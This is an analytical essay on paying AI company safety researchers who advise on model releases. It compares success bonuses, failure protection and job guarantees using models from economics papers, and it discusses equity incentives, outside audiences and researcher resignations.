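In this example, low-ability advisers get scattered signals, so they give the less common advice more often than high-ability advisers do. Uncommon advice therefore looks like poor judgement, whether it is recommending a release when few people do or objecting when nearly everyone is in favour, and advisers protect their reputations by giving the same advice as most others.

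The proof that a larger bonus raises the rate of risky recommendations holds fixed what observers think of an adviser after a success, a failure or safe advice. The result is then obvious, since *b* appears only in the denominator of the cutoff formula. In the table, however, observers know how often advisers recommend risky releases, and they revise their opinions accordingly. Lukyanov and Vlasova also hold *S* and *F* fixed when they invert the cutoff formula.

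The rates in the table are also unstable. With no bonus, the example balances at a rate of about 53 percent, where the marginal adviser is indifferent between recommending and objecting. If leadership then introduces the 0.022 bonus that the table gives for 50 percent, advisers have a reason to recommend slightly more. Observers notice, and safe advice looks a little worse, which gives advisers another reason to recommend more. The rate keeps rising until advisers recommend every release, instead of settling at 50 percent. If the rate had started well below 50 percent, the same bonus would have been too small to stop it falling towards zero.

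All this depends on low-ability advisers using the same signal cutoff as everyone else. If they know that their signals are unreliable, they will need a stronger signal to be equally confident. If both kinds of adviser instead recommend at the same confidence, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the bonus needed is −0.51 for a 20 percent recommendation rate among high-ability advisers, 0.02 for 50 percent and 1.40 for 80 percent. The bonus then rises with the target, as it should. Whether a bonus raises or lowers the recommendation rate can therefore depend on how well advisers know their own ability, which leadership is poorly placed to judge.

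### When a bonus settles the outcome

A contract **supports** a cutoff if advisers are content to use that cutoff when everyone expects them to. It **implements** the cutoff if they could not end up doing anything else. Each positive bonus in the September table supports its target rate, but none implements it.

Lukyanov and colleagues draw this distinction themselves in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* and set out to close the gap. Their solution relies on the adviser's own stake in how the release turns out. To see what the stake does, return to their example with precisions of 0.8 and 0.2. Their formulas give the reputational gain and loss at each rate, and the bonus that supports it, with and without a stake:

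| Target rate | Gain from success (*S*) | Loss from failure (*F*) | Bonus with no stake | Bonus with a stake of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.022 | −0.163 |
| 40% | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.036 | −0.037 |
| 60% | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.131 |
| 80% | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.377 |

The loss from a failure is six times as large when advisers recommend one release in five as when they recommend four in five. If advisers recommend nearly every release, a recommendation is weak evidence of how good their judgement is.

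Without a stake, the bonus needed to support a given recommendation rate rises until the rate reaches about 61 percent, then falls. A bonus of 0.035 therefore supports both a 37.5 percent rate and an 80 percent rate, and leadership can't choose between them by changing the contract. Only the 37.5 percent rate is stable. If observers expect slightly less than 80 percent, advisers become more cautious until the rate drops to 37.5 percent. If observers expect slightly more, advisers end up recommending everything.

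With the original stake of 0.4, the required bonus rises steadily with the target recommendation rate, so each bonus corresponds to a single rate. The two negative entries are for target rates below 45 percent, the rate at which these advisers recommend release with no bonus, so a success bonus can't produce those rates.

The condition Lukyanov and colleagues impose is called **uniform success dominance**. On the scale used in the example, it requires

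*g* > *r*(1 − *r*)(*h* − *l*) / (1 − *a*).

Here *g* is the adviser's stake in a success, *r* is their reputation beforehand, *h* and *l* are the precisions of high- and low-ability advisers, and *a* is the average precision. The right-hand side is the most reputation an adviser could lose from a success, whatever observers believe about how advisers choose. The loss is largest when observers think advisers recommend only the releases that look least promising. A success then suggests that the adviser misread the evidence, and in the example it cuts their reputation from 0.50 to 0.20. The adviser still gains overall from a success if the stake is above 0.30, as it is here.

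Under this condition, they prove that a contract that supports a rate above the no-bonus rate also implements that rate, as long as advisers sometimes recommend a release and sometimes don't. Most of the paper concerns payments after a failure, but the proof also covers an employer that pays only for success. They acknowledge that the condition is stricter than some steps of the proof need. In the example, a stake of 0.04 would be enough to make the required success bonus rise with the target throughout. The larger stake is there to exclude odd equilibria in which advisers recommend only the weak cases.

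A stake in the outcome also helps with the September table, although the proof doesn't cover that case. With a gain and loss of 0.4 added, the five bonuses become −0.09, −0.04, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.21, which rise in the right order.

Do safety researchers have a stake this large? If the difference between a certainly excellent reputation and a certainly poor one were worth $2 million over a career, a stake of 0.30 would be $600,000 for a single release. Equity could supply some of it, though the share price also depends on many other things. A researcher who cares strongly about the people a release could help or hurt might value the outcome at more than $600,000, but leadership can't determine that value from the researcher's pay.

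Even when the stake is large enough, the result has another gap. If nobody ever recommends a release, observers have no record of what happens after a recommendation, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they would think if they saw one. If they would take any recommendation as proof of low ability, an adviser in the example with the highest possible confidence, 75 percent, would stay silent unless the bonus was above 0.4, ten times the 0.04 that supports a recommendation rate of 50 percent. Lukyanov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that observers would attribute an unexpected recommendation to very strong evidence. That is plausible for an engineer with a good design, but colleagues on a safety team that had never approved a release might be more suspicious of the first person who did.

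The proof also relies on the employer's promise to carry out every recommendation. Leaders who can refuse may react to the bonus itself. In the example at the start, a bonus of 3 lowers the average confidence behind a recommendation from 90 percent to 75 percent. If leaders can't tell strong recommendations from weak ones and want to be at least 80 percent sure before releasing a model, they would accept every recommendation before the bonus and none afterwards.

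*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary performance pay. Workers choose whether to make an effort that their employer can't see, and future employers learn more about ability from a success if they believe the worker was trying. Suppose a worker needs a total reward of 10 for success to make the effort worthwhile, and success raises future pay by 4 if future employers expect effort but by nothing if they expect shirking. With a bonus of 6, the worker makes the effort if they expect it and shirks if they don't, so either expectation can turn out to be correct. The bonus has to be 10 to make effort worthwhile whatever future employers expect.

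Gan and Li found that it is cheaper to pay similar workers different bonuses and keep each one private. If the career reward grows in proportion to the share of workers whom employers expect to try, the best scheme spreads bonuses evenly between 6 and 10, averaging 8. Workers with the largest bonuses make the effort whatever anyone expects. Outsiders know this, so they take results from that company more seriously, which makes effort worthwhile for workers with slightly smaller bonuses, and so on down to the smallest. The scheme fails if outsiders can see who got which bonus. It also concerns effort rather than advice, so it doesn't solve the problem of recommendation rates. But a company that sets the smallest bonus that could work faces the same risk, because whether that bonus works depends on what other people expect.

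### What leadership would have to know

Lukyanov and Vlasova say an employer can reach a target rate by adjusting only the bonus, "without estimating the entire model". They suggest setting a target for each area of work and each level of reputation, calculating the bonus, and adjusting it from time to time. But to calculate the bonus, the employer still needs to know each adviser's *S* and *F*, and how their confidence is distributed across the cases they see.

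Career stakes differ between people, and leadership can misjudge them. In the first example, suppose leadership pays everyone a bonus of 3 because it believes that *F* is 4, but one adviser has an *F* of 2 and another has an *F* of 6. The first recommends releases down to a confidence of 33 percent, and the second only down to 60 percent. Together they recommend 53 percent of releases, which is close to leadership's 50 percent target, so leadership would have little reason to suspect that the first adviser was recommending releases that would probably go badly.

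Asking advisers what they stand to gain or lose is unlikely to help if they know how the company will use the answer. At a cutoff of 50 percent, each extra $1 of career loss an adviser claims to fear adds $1 to the bonus. Even a perfect measurement might become outdated, because the gain and loss depend on how often advisers recommend risky releases, which the bonus is meant to change.

The recommendation rate depends just as much on how advisers' confidence is distributed. With the same bonus of 3 and cutoff of 50 percent, advisers recommend half of releases if their confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but every release if it never falls below 60 percent. Lukyanov and Vlasova say an employer needs to know this distribution. Leadership sees only recommendations, so it would have to ask advisers to write down their probabilities, and advisers might report these less honestly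 once their pay depended on them.

Leadership could instead set a bonus, watch the recommendation rate, and adjust. That is reasonable where an adviser handles hundreds of similar cases a year, but an AI company makes far fewer decisions about releasing frontier models. If the true recommendation rate were 50 percent, the number of recommendations in ten decisions would fall anywhere from three to seven about 90 percent of the time. It would therefore take years to find out whether a change in the bonus had worked, and by then the models, and probably the advisers, would be different.

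A fixed target rate would also be dangerous if models became riskier. Suppose the next generation is harder to make safe, and confidence now spreads from 0 to 80 percent. With the cutoff still at 50 percent, the recommendation rate falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, as it should. A leadership committed to a 50 percent rate would respond to the greater danger by raising the bonus from 3 to 5. That would lower the cutoff to 40 percent, so safety researchers would be paid to accept worse odds.

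It makes more sense to choose the confidence cutoff and let the recommendation rate vary with the models. The formula then needs only the career stakes, *S* and *F*, not the distribution of confidence, provided those stakes don't change. Leadership would have to decide openly how sure advisers should be before recommending a release, and would have no target number of releases.

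## Paying after failure instead of after success

Once leadership has chosen how sure an adviser should be before recommending a release, it still has to choose when to pay. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, proposed paying after a success. They reversed that advice in their 2026 rewrite, arguing that the cheapest way to encourage risky advice is to protect advisers whose recommended release goes badly, and that a company should add success bonuses only when it can't offer enough of this protection. Success bonuses cost more than necessary, but they can still make advisers bolder, as Lukyanov and Vlasova continued to argue in the June 2026 revision of their companion paper.

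**Failure protection**, *f*, is a payment or job guarantee that applies only after a recommended release has gone badly. Like the success bonus, it only adds to the adviser's pay, so limited liability allows it.

### What it costs to persuade the marginal adviser

In the earlier example, the adviser gains 1 unit of career value ($100,000) if a recommended release goes well and loses 4 units if it goes badly. Leadership again wants a cutoff of 50 percent, at which the encouragement deficit, *D*, is 1.5 units.

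The marginal adviser collects a success bonus with probability *c* and failure protection with probability 1 − *c*. To make up the deficit, the payments must therefore be

*b* = *D*/*c* and *f* = *D*/(1 − *c*).

At a cutoff of 50 percent, the success bonus and the failure protection both come to 3, or $300,000, but the company would pay the bonus much more often. If advisers' confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, those who recommend a release are between 50 and 100 percent confident, with an average of 75 percent. Three in four of their releases go well. The success bonus then costs 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 per recommendation, or $225,000, while failure protection costs 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or $75,000.

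Much of the success bonus is spent on releases the adviser would have recommended anyway. Without extra pay, this adviser would recommend releases at 80 percent confidence or more, which is 20 cases in a hundred. With either payment, the adviser recommends 50. Because few of the original 20 fail, they account for 48 percent of what the company spends on success bonuses but only 16 percent of what it would spend on failure protection.

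The same comparison works for any cutoff. Let *m* be the average confidence of everyone who recommends. Raising the marginal adviser's expected payoff by $1 costs the company, per recommendation,

*m*/*c* through a success bonus, and (1 − *m*)/(1 − *c*) through failure protection.

Since *m* is above *c*, the first is always more than $1 and the second always less. In the example they are $1.50 and 50 cents. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that failure protection is the cheapest option for any continuous spread of confidence. Their proof doesn't assume that advisers dislike risk. It relies only on the fact that people who recommend something are on average more confident than someone only just confident enough to recommend it.

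Paying someone after a failure sounds like an invitation to fail. With protection of 3, however, the adviser in the example still ends up 1 worse off after a failure and 1 better off after a success, and so wants the release to go well. For an adviser who cares only about career and pay, the formula can be rewritten as

*f* = *F* − *S* × *c*/(1 − *c*),

where *S* and *F* are again the career gain from a success and the career loss from a failure. When a success helps the adviser's career, the right amount of protection is always smaller than the loss it offsets.

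Leadership has to know that loss, and misjudging it distorts recommendations more under failure protection than under a success bonus. Suppose again that leadership believes *F* is 4, but one adviser has an *F* of 2 and another has an *F* of 6. With a success bonus of 3, the first recommends releases down to 33 percent confidence and the second down to 60 percent. With failure protection of 3, the second adviser recommends releases only down to 75 percent confidence. The first now gains 1 whether the release succeeds or fails, and so recommends every release. If the first adviser's loss were any smaller, they would gain more from a failure than from a success. Leadership has to weigh the saving of $150,000 per recommendation against the risk of misjudging the loss, which Lukyanov and colleagues avoid by assuming that the employer knows the adviser's stakes.

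They also assume a fixed base salary. If the company can lower the salary of someone who receives a valuable bonus, any two contracts that are equally attractive to the adviser cost the same overall. Failure protection then costs no more than the bonus, but it may not be cheaper. The saving is therefore clearest for existing staff whose salaries are settled. Much of it could disappear when a new researcher negotiates salary while comparing offers from several AI companies.

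### Why full correction is never worth it

Lukyanov and colleagues illustrate their result with the advisers from the earlier example, whose precisions are 0.8 and 0.2 and whose own stake in the release is 0.4. They add an employer that gains 10 from a success and loses 10 from a failure, on the same scale as before. The employer wants advisers to recommend any release with at least even odds of success, but without extra pay they recommend one only when they are at least 52.5 percent confident it will succeed.

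The employer's best choice is to lower the cutoff to 50.8 percent, which requires a protection payment of 0.028 after each failure. A success bonus that achieved the same cutoff would be almost the same size, at 0.027. But in a hundred cases, advisers would recommend about 48 releases, of which 30 would succeed and 18 would fail, so the employer would pay protection less often than the bonus. The expected cost per case is 0.0051 for failure protection, about 39 percent less than the 0.0084 for the success bonus.

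It may seem odd that the employer doesn't go all the way to 50 percent. The formulas allow a comparison of the alternatives, counting both the pay and the value of good releases that cautious advisers hold back:

| Policy | Cutoff | Value lost to caution | Expected pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pay | 52.5% | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.0126 |
| Best success bonus | 51.2% | 0.0031 | 0.0059 | 0.0090 |
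| Best failure protection | 50.8% | 0.0012 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |
| Full correction by failure protection | 50% | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Full correction by success bonus | 50% | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

On average, this employer gains nothing from a release with exactly even odds, so it loses almost nothing if advisers hold back the few releases just above that point, and it immediately saves money on protection. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally, and that the best policy is either to leave the advisers' caution alone or to correct part of it. In this example, correcting all of it with a success bonus would leave the employer hardly better off than doing nothing.

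If the employer's stake were a hundred times as large and nothing else changed, its best cutoff would be within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50 percent. When a release could be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, saving an adviser's extra pay doesn't justify leaving much of the caution uncorrected.

It matters much more whose gains and losses determine the ideal cutoff. If the employer gains *G* from a success and loses *L* from a failure, its ideal cutoff is *L*/(*G* + *L*). When both are 10, that is 50 percent. If the public also lost 80 from a failure and the employer didn't have to cover that loss, the ideal cutoff for everyone together would be 90/100, or 90 percent. By that standard, the advisers in the example would already be far too bold, and failure protection would make them bolder.

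### When the company can't pay enough after a failure

Leadership may be unable to promise as much protection as the formula requires. Lukyanov and colleagues mention rules for taking back pay, concerns about fairness between employees, and the embarrassment of explaining a payment that follows a failed project. They therefore work out the cheapest contract when protection has a cap. The company should offer protection up to the cap and make up the rest with a success bonus of

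(1 − *c*)/*c* × (*f* − cap).

In the first example, the adviser needs protection of 3 at a cutoff of 50 percent. With a cap of 2, the company would pay 2 after a failure and 1 after a success. The average cost per recommendation would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, compared with 0.75 without the cap and 2.25 with a success bonus alone.

A lower cap makes encouragement more expensive, so the company offers less of it, or perhaps none, and advice becomes more cautious. If the employer in the illustration stood to gain or lose 3.5 instead of 10, some failure protection would still be worth offering, but a success bonus would not. A company that forbids payments after failure might therefore have over-cautious advisers simply because it has ruled out the cheaper remedy. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for this effect where a company introduces a cap for unrelated reasons.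 They also show that confidential internal review can replace some of the protection.

### Protection against a one-in-a-thousand disaster

These examples have cutoffs near 50 percent, where failures are common. Nobody would accept even odds of a catastrophe from a new AI model. Suppose instead that leadership wants advisers to recommend a release only when they are at least 99.9 percent sure that it won't cause a disaster, and that a marginal adviser needs $10,000 of encouragement. The advisers who do recommend are 99.95 percent sure on average. Lukyanov and colleagues don't consider a case like this, but their formulas give the payments:

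| | Success bonus | Failure protection |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $10,010 | $10,000,000 |
| When the company pays | 1,999 times in 2,000 | Once in 2,000 times |
| Average cost per recommendation | $10,005 | $5,000 |

Failure protection costs half as much on average, but the company has to promise $10 million to the person who recommended the release that caused the disaster. By then it may be facing lawsuits or bankruptcy, and its board would have strong reasons to try to get out of the contract. An adviser who foresees this will put little trust in the promise. The company also couldn't build a record of keeping it, because at one recommended release a month it would expect one disaster in about 167 years.

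If the company promised less protection, capped at $1 million, it would also have to pay a success bonus of $9,009. The average cost would be $9,505 per recommendation, only 5 percent less than with the success bonus alone.

The success bonus has a different weakness here, which is that its expected value changes little with the risk the adviser sees. It is worth $10,005 on average to an adviser who is 99.95 percent confident and $9,009 to one who is 90 percent confident. The second adviser sees 200 times the risk of disaster but expects only about a tenth less from the bonus. Almost every release will go well by this measure, so the bonus is close to a flat payment for recommending release.

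The less confident adviser hesitates to say yes because a disaster would hurt them personally. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, an adviser who cares only about career and pay, and whose career doesn't suffer from a success, would need $10,000 to say yes only if they stood to lose at least $10 million in a disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $10,000. Even someone on the $555,000 salary that OpenAI offered its head of preparedness would have to lose about 18 years of pay, almost an entire career, and most safety researchers have less to lose.

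An adviser who cares about the people a disaster would hurt could have more to lose from one. Suppose an adviser would give up $20 million to avoid having recommended a disastrous release, and gains $10,000 from a successful one. A $10,010 bonus then produces the intended cutoff of 99.9 percent. If leadership overpaid by 11 percent, the cutoff would fall only to about 99.89 percent.

Now suppose that the adviser needs an average gain of $10,000 to recommend any release, however confident they are, perhaps because every recommendation means weeks of arguing with sceptical colleagues. The same 11 percent overpayment, a bonus of $11,111 instead of $10,010, would lower the cutoff from 99.9 to 90 percent confidence, so the adviser would accept a hundred times as much risk for about $1,100 more. Failure protection would be even worse, because the adviser would recommend exactly the releases they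 considered too dangerous. A promise of $10 million after a disaster is worth $1 million on average at 90 percent confidence, but only $5,000 at 99.95 percent, which is less than the $10,000 the adviser needs.

Leadership could not easily tell these two advisers apart, because both need about $10,000 at the intended cutoff. The model rules out the second kind by assuming that advisers have a large enough personal stake in success. When disasters are rare, that assumption is the main reason advisers in the model don't make dangerous recommendations, and neither payment can replace it.

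### Job guarantees instead of cash

A company can protect an adviser by credibly promising to keep and promote them after an honest failure. If $300,000 of the $400,000 career loss in the first example came from losing a job or a promotion at the company, this promise would have the same effect as $300,000 of failure protection. It costs no extra cash, but the company might keep someone it would otherwise have replaced. In the earlier example with 400 cases, a failure lowered the chance that an adviser had high ability from 50 to 40 percent, so the advisers kept after a failure would be somewhat less promising than average.

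A job guarantee can't restore the adviser's reputation with other employers. If $300,000 of the loss came from outside the company, the guarantee would cover only the remaining $100,000, and the company would still have to pay $200,000 in cash. After a serious disaster, the job itself might disappear, and shares that continued to vest might be worth little.

General job security also differs from failure protection because it covers people who advise against a release. On OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a fixed term longer than the present one year would protect a member who recommended a release that went badly, but also one who annoyed leadership by opposing a release. If opposing releases is the greater threat to renewal, longer terms would encourage cautious advice. A guarantee that applied only after failed releases would encourage members to recommend risky ones.

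Promotions can create the same kind of caution. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) models a company whose employees choose between a safe task with a certain result and a risky task that succeeds or fails. Each employee privately knows how well suited they are to the risky task, but nobody knows who is talented. A success on the risky task is evidence of talent, and the company promotes the people who seem most talented.

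When promotions are plentiful, employees who choose the safe task will probably be promoted, and a visible failure is the main way to miss out. This makes them too cautious. Madsen and colleagues find that if the company uses bonuses to encourage risk, it should pay them specifically for failures. When promotions are scarce, a safe result isn't impressive enough to earn one, so employees take too many risks and the company should reward routine work instead. A fast-growing AI company with many senior posts to fill would be closer to the first case. However, as with Chen's surgeons, talent in this model makes success itself more likely.

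Madsen and colleagues also compare cash with promotions as rewards. Bonuses are better for a small change in behaviour, because promoting less talented people harms the company. For a large change, giving promotions to people who failed at a risky task can be better. This leaves fewer promotions for others, which also makes the safe task less attractive, and a bonus doesn't do that.

Another problem with cash and guarantees is that they protect careless advisers as well as careful ones. Lukyanov and colleagues leave this out by assuming that the adviser gets evidence without effort, but evaluators have to plan and run tests. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) analyses a worker who runs a series of experiments to learn whether a project will be cheap to carry out, and then carries it out. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries. If hidden effort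 is the main problem, the employer should reward only success, since a failure may mean that the worker didn't try.

An employer may again have reason to reward failure when the person being paid also knows privately how promising the project is. Khalil and colleagues find that the employer may then offer separate contracts for optimists and pessimists, and may include a reward after failure in the pessimists' contract so that people reveal what they believe by the contract they choose. This reward makes sense when the experiments are accurate, and the reward for success has to remain larger so that pessimists keep working. A company that protected safety researchers after failed releases would similarly need a way to check that they had done the testing properly.

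### Experiments on tolerance for failure

The idea of tolerating failure is older than the work on advisers. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studied how to pay people who can either repeat a method that works or try a new one. New methods often fail at first, so ordinary performance pay discourages people from trying them. Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure, then rewards long-term success. It also requires a commitment to a long-term pay plan, job security and prompt feedback. For executives, this could mean stock options that take years to vest, better terms on options that have lost their value, and a golden parachute (a large payment on dismissal).

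Manso argues for a similar kind of pay, but for a different reason. He wants people to learn from early failures and do better later, while Lukyanov and colleagues want to change one recommendation at the lowest cost, whether or not anyone learns from the result.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the learning argument with 379 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for selling in the business district. Selling at a school was the most profitable strategy but needed a very different recipe and price, so people who explored were likely to earn less at first than those who followed the letter.

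One group received a fixed wage, another received half of its profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten rounds only. The third group could fail early without losing pay. In the final round, about 80 percent of this group sold at the school, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those paid for all rounds. The third group also made the highest average profit per round, at 111 units of the game's currency, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the group paid for all rounds.

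Two further groups come closer to testing failure protection. Both had the same pay as the third group, but the game ended after ten rounds for anyone whose early profits were too low. People could avoid this by following the previous manager's advice. Only one of the two groups would receive $2.50 if the game ended early. In the first ten rounds, people who faced the threat without this payment tried other locations 47 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those with the payment and 82 percent for those who faced no threat. Job security therefore encouraged more exploration than a modest payment on dismissal did.

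Among people who survived to the final round, 45 percent of those without a parachute and 65 percent of those with one were selling at the school, the best location. That comparison leaves out everyone whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included them and looked at locations after ten rounds, the parachute's effect on finding the best location was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that a parachute makes people try new things is stronger than the evidence that it helps them succeed.

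In *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, Huang, Jiang and Li (2026) registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in the United States. Only the Shanghai part will retest the parachute, because the American part is limited to the first three kinds of pay. The registry still listed the study as under way in March 2026.

Nobody in the lemonade game gave advice or had a professional reputation to protect, so the experiment can't test the cost advantage that Lukyanov and colleagues found. A player who chose the wrong location also lost only imaginary profits and perhaps a few dollars, and the choice affected no one else.

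Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the careers of scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, with those of scientists on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health, according to MIT News. The institute funds people for longer and lets them change direction, while the government grants have shorter review cycles and support more specific proposals. In effect, the institute's scientists have time for an experiment to fail before anyone decides whether to renew their funding.

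The study followed the work of 73 life scientists through 2006. The institute had selected them from 1993 to 1995. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, the study compared them with two groups of similarly accomplished government-funded scientists, 393 who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held grants for especially promising projects. The researchers counted articles among the most cited 5 percent and 1 percent in their fields, and checked how often scientists began using new keywords, as a sign of moving to new topics.

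The scientists at the institute did better, by a margin that may be too good to be true, according to the blog Nintil. The institute chose whom to support, so it may have spotted promise that even careful matching on prizes and past publications missed. Nintil also notes that the institute funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay was unsure how well the approach would work on a larger scale. Safety researchers at leading AI companies may be a similarly select group. But a failed biology experiment usually wastes some of the funder's money and the scientist's time, whereas most of the harm from a failed AI release may fall on the public.

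## Whether safety staff are too cautious or too bold to begin with

Success bonuses, failure protection and job guarantees after failure all make advisers bolder, so they help only if advisers would otherwise recommend too few releases. In the model of Lukyanov and colleagues, advisers without extra pay always recommend too few. This is partly because the adviser's gains from success and losses from failure are proportional to the employer's, so they would agree on every case if the adviser had no career concerns. A safety researcher at an AI company usually owns shares in it and advises on risks that fall largely on people outside it. Either fact could make the encouragement deficit, *D*, negative, meaning the researcher would recommend too many releases even without a bonus.

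### When the launch itself pays

Consider again the advisers with a stake of 0.4 in a release, whose *D* at 50 percent confidence is 0.02, all of it expected loss of reputation. Now suppose that the launch raises the value of an adviser's shares by 0.05, and that the adviser keeps this gain whatever happens afterwards. The deficit becomes

*D* = 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03.

If the difference between a certainly excellent and a certainly poor reputation is again worth $2 million, the reputational loss is $40,000 and the equity gain is $100,000. A researcher with $2 million in shares would gain $100,000 from a launch that made the company 5 percent more valuable. If investors already expect the launch, the share price won't rise when it happens, but it would fall if the company announced a delay, so the researcher's incentive is the same.

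By the paper's formulas, the cutoff is then about 46 percent instead of 52.5, and advisers recommend release in 58 cases out of 100 instead of 45, while the employer wanted 50. A success bonus or failure protection would make them recommend release even more often, and limited liability rules out fines. Leadership could pay 0.03, or $60,000, for each recommendation against release, which would cost an average of $30,000 per case at the intended cutoff. Or it could reduce the adviser's gain from the launch, in this example by three-fifths. Removing all of that gain would make advisers too cautious again, which would again give leadership a reason to pay a success bonus.

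Paying people to hold back has precedents. *Rewarding Idleness* (Canidio and Gall, 2018) models workers who choose between a visible project that reveals their ability and a routine task that doesn't. Workers who still need to build a reputation are drawn to the visible project even when it will probably lose money, because the employer bears the loss. The employer may respond by paying for the routine task, or by making idleness more pleasant with swimming pools and climbing walls. For some promising workers, balancing the incentives is so expensive that the employer has them take the visible project every time. An AI company could not sensibly have its safety staff recommend release every time. Canidio and Gall also mention American health plans that pay doctors a bonus if the treatments they prescribe cost less than a set amount. A doctor can earn this bonus by withholding necessary treatments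 as well as needless ones.

The adviser in the example can make the $100,000 gain only if the company lets them sell before anyone knows how the release went. If they must hold the shares until then, and the shares rise by 0.05 after a success or fall by 0.05 after a failure, the equity adds to their stake in the outcome. At 50 percent confidence, *D* stays at 0.02, and the cutoff moves only from 52.5 to 52.2 percent. So the same shares can make an adviser too bold or barely affect the advice, depending on when the company allows a sale.

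The effect also depends on whether the advice matters. If leadership would release the model six times in ten even after an objection, recommending it raises the chance of a launch by only 40 percentage points. The equity gain from recommending is then 0.02 on average, and it exactly cancels the reputational loss. (This assumes that an overruled objection does nothing for the adviser's reputation.)

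No published study appears to measure how equity affects safety advice. The size of the effect probably differs between companies. One model matters less to the value of Alphabet, which also earns money from search and advertising, than to that of a company that sells little except AI. However, Google DeepMind's staff can sell their shares more easily. At a company that arranges occasional share sales for staff, researchers could check whether safety recommendations become bolder in the months before a sale. If they do, equity would be a likely reason.

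Internal review can turn *D* negative even without equity. Lukyanov and colleagues consider a reviewer who catches some bad projects before launch, which spares the adviser some failures. In their example, at the 50.8 percent cutoff that was best for the employer, the deficit disappears once the reviewer catches about 5 percent of bad projects if outsiders never hear about the vetoes, or about 7 percent if they do. If the reviewer catches more than that, advisers are too bold for that cutoff. Leadership might reasonably accept a lower cutoff when someone is checking, but a company that holds to a fixed standard of confidence and reviews releases at several stages could easily catch enough bad releases to make its advisers too bold.

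### Two audiences for one objection

In the model, a single audience judges advisers only on their forecasting skill. In practice, an objection also affects what people think of the adviser's character. Leadership may find the adviser difficult, while a safety organisation or a government testing institute may conclude that the adviser can be trusted under pressure.

Suppose an objection loses the adviser 0.02 in standing with leadership and would gain 0.10 with outsiders if they heard of it, but they hear of only one objection in twenty. The average outside gain is then 0.005. Adding both effects to the equity example moves *D* from −0.03 to −0.045, which makes the adviser bolder still. If outsiders heard of every objection, *D* would be +0.05 and the adviser would be too cautious. The numbers are invented, but they show that whether an adviser is too bold or too cautious can depend on how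 often outsiders hear of objections.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that speaking to two audiences at once can make people more honest than speaking to either alone. For example, suppose an adviser knows whether a release is sound or flawed. Leadership rewards a report of "sound" with 2, whether or not it is true. Outsiders reward a report of "flawed" with 3 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Alone with leadership, the adviser always reports "sound", and alone with outsiders, always "flawed", so neither audience learns anything. If both audiences read the same report, the adviser gets a larger reward for telling the truth, whether the release is sound or flawed. This only works if the rewards are roughly balanced. If outsiders rewarded every report of "flawed" with 3, the adviser would always report "flawed" to the two audiences together.

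A published risk report reaches both leaders and outside readers, but a recommendation to an internal committee usually reaches only the leaders, who also decide whether the adviser keeps the job.

There is some evidence that safety staff face pressure from inside their companies. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pushed to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week, to meet a launch date leadership had already chosen. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but agreed that the launch had been stressful.

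Several people who left OpenAI that year did well afterwards. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May, wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. He kept the shares when OpenAI dropped its threat to take them, and went on to lead a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety with outside researchers for comment. He later started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

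These cases suggest that other laboratories, donors and investors don't necessarily hold publicly breaking with an employer against a researcher. But these are the cases people remember, and they wouldn't include a junior evaluator who objected, lost a promotion and quietly left. Also, none of the three left because of advice against a particular release.

More departures followed in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, concerned that neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly, according to *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (Associated Press, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the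 Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after his post, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. A week after the post, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards in a letter that cited "multiple whistleblower accounts". Staff who dissent can clearly find an outside audience, though that doesn't guarantee them a job offer.

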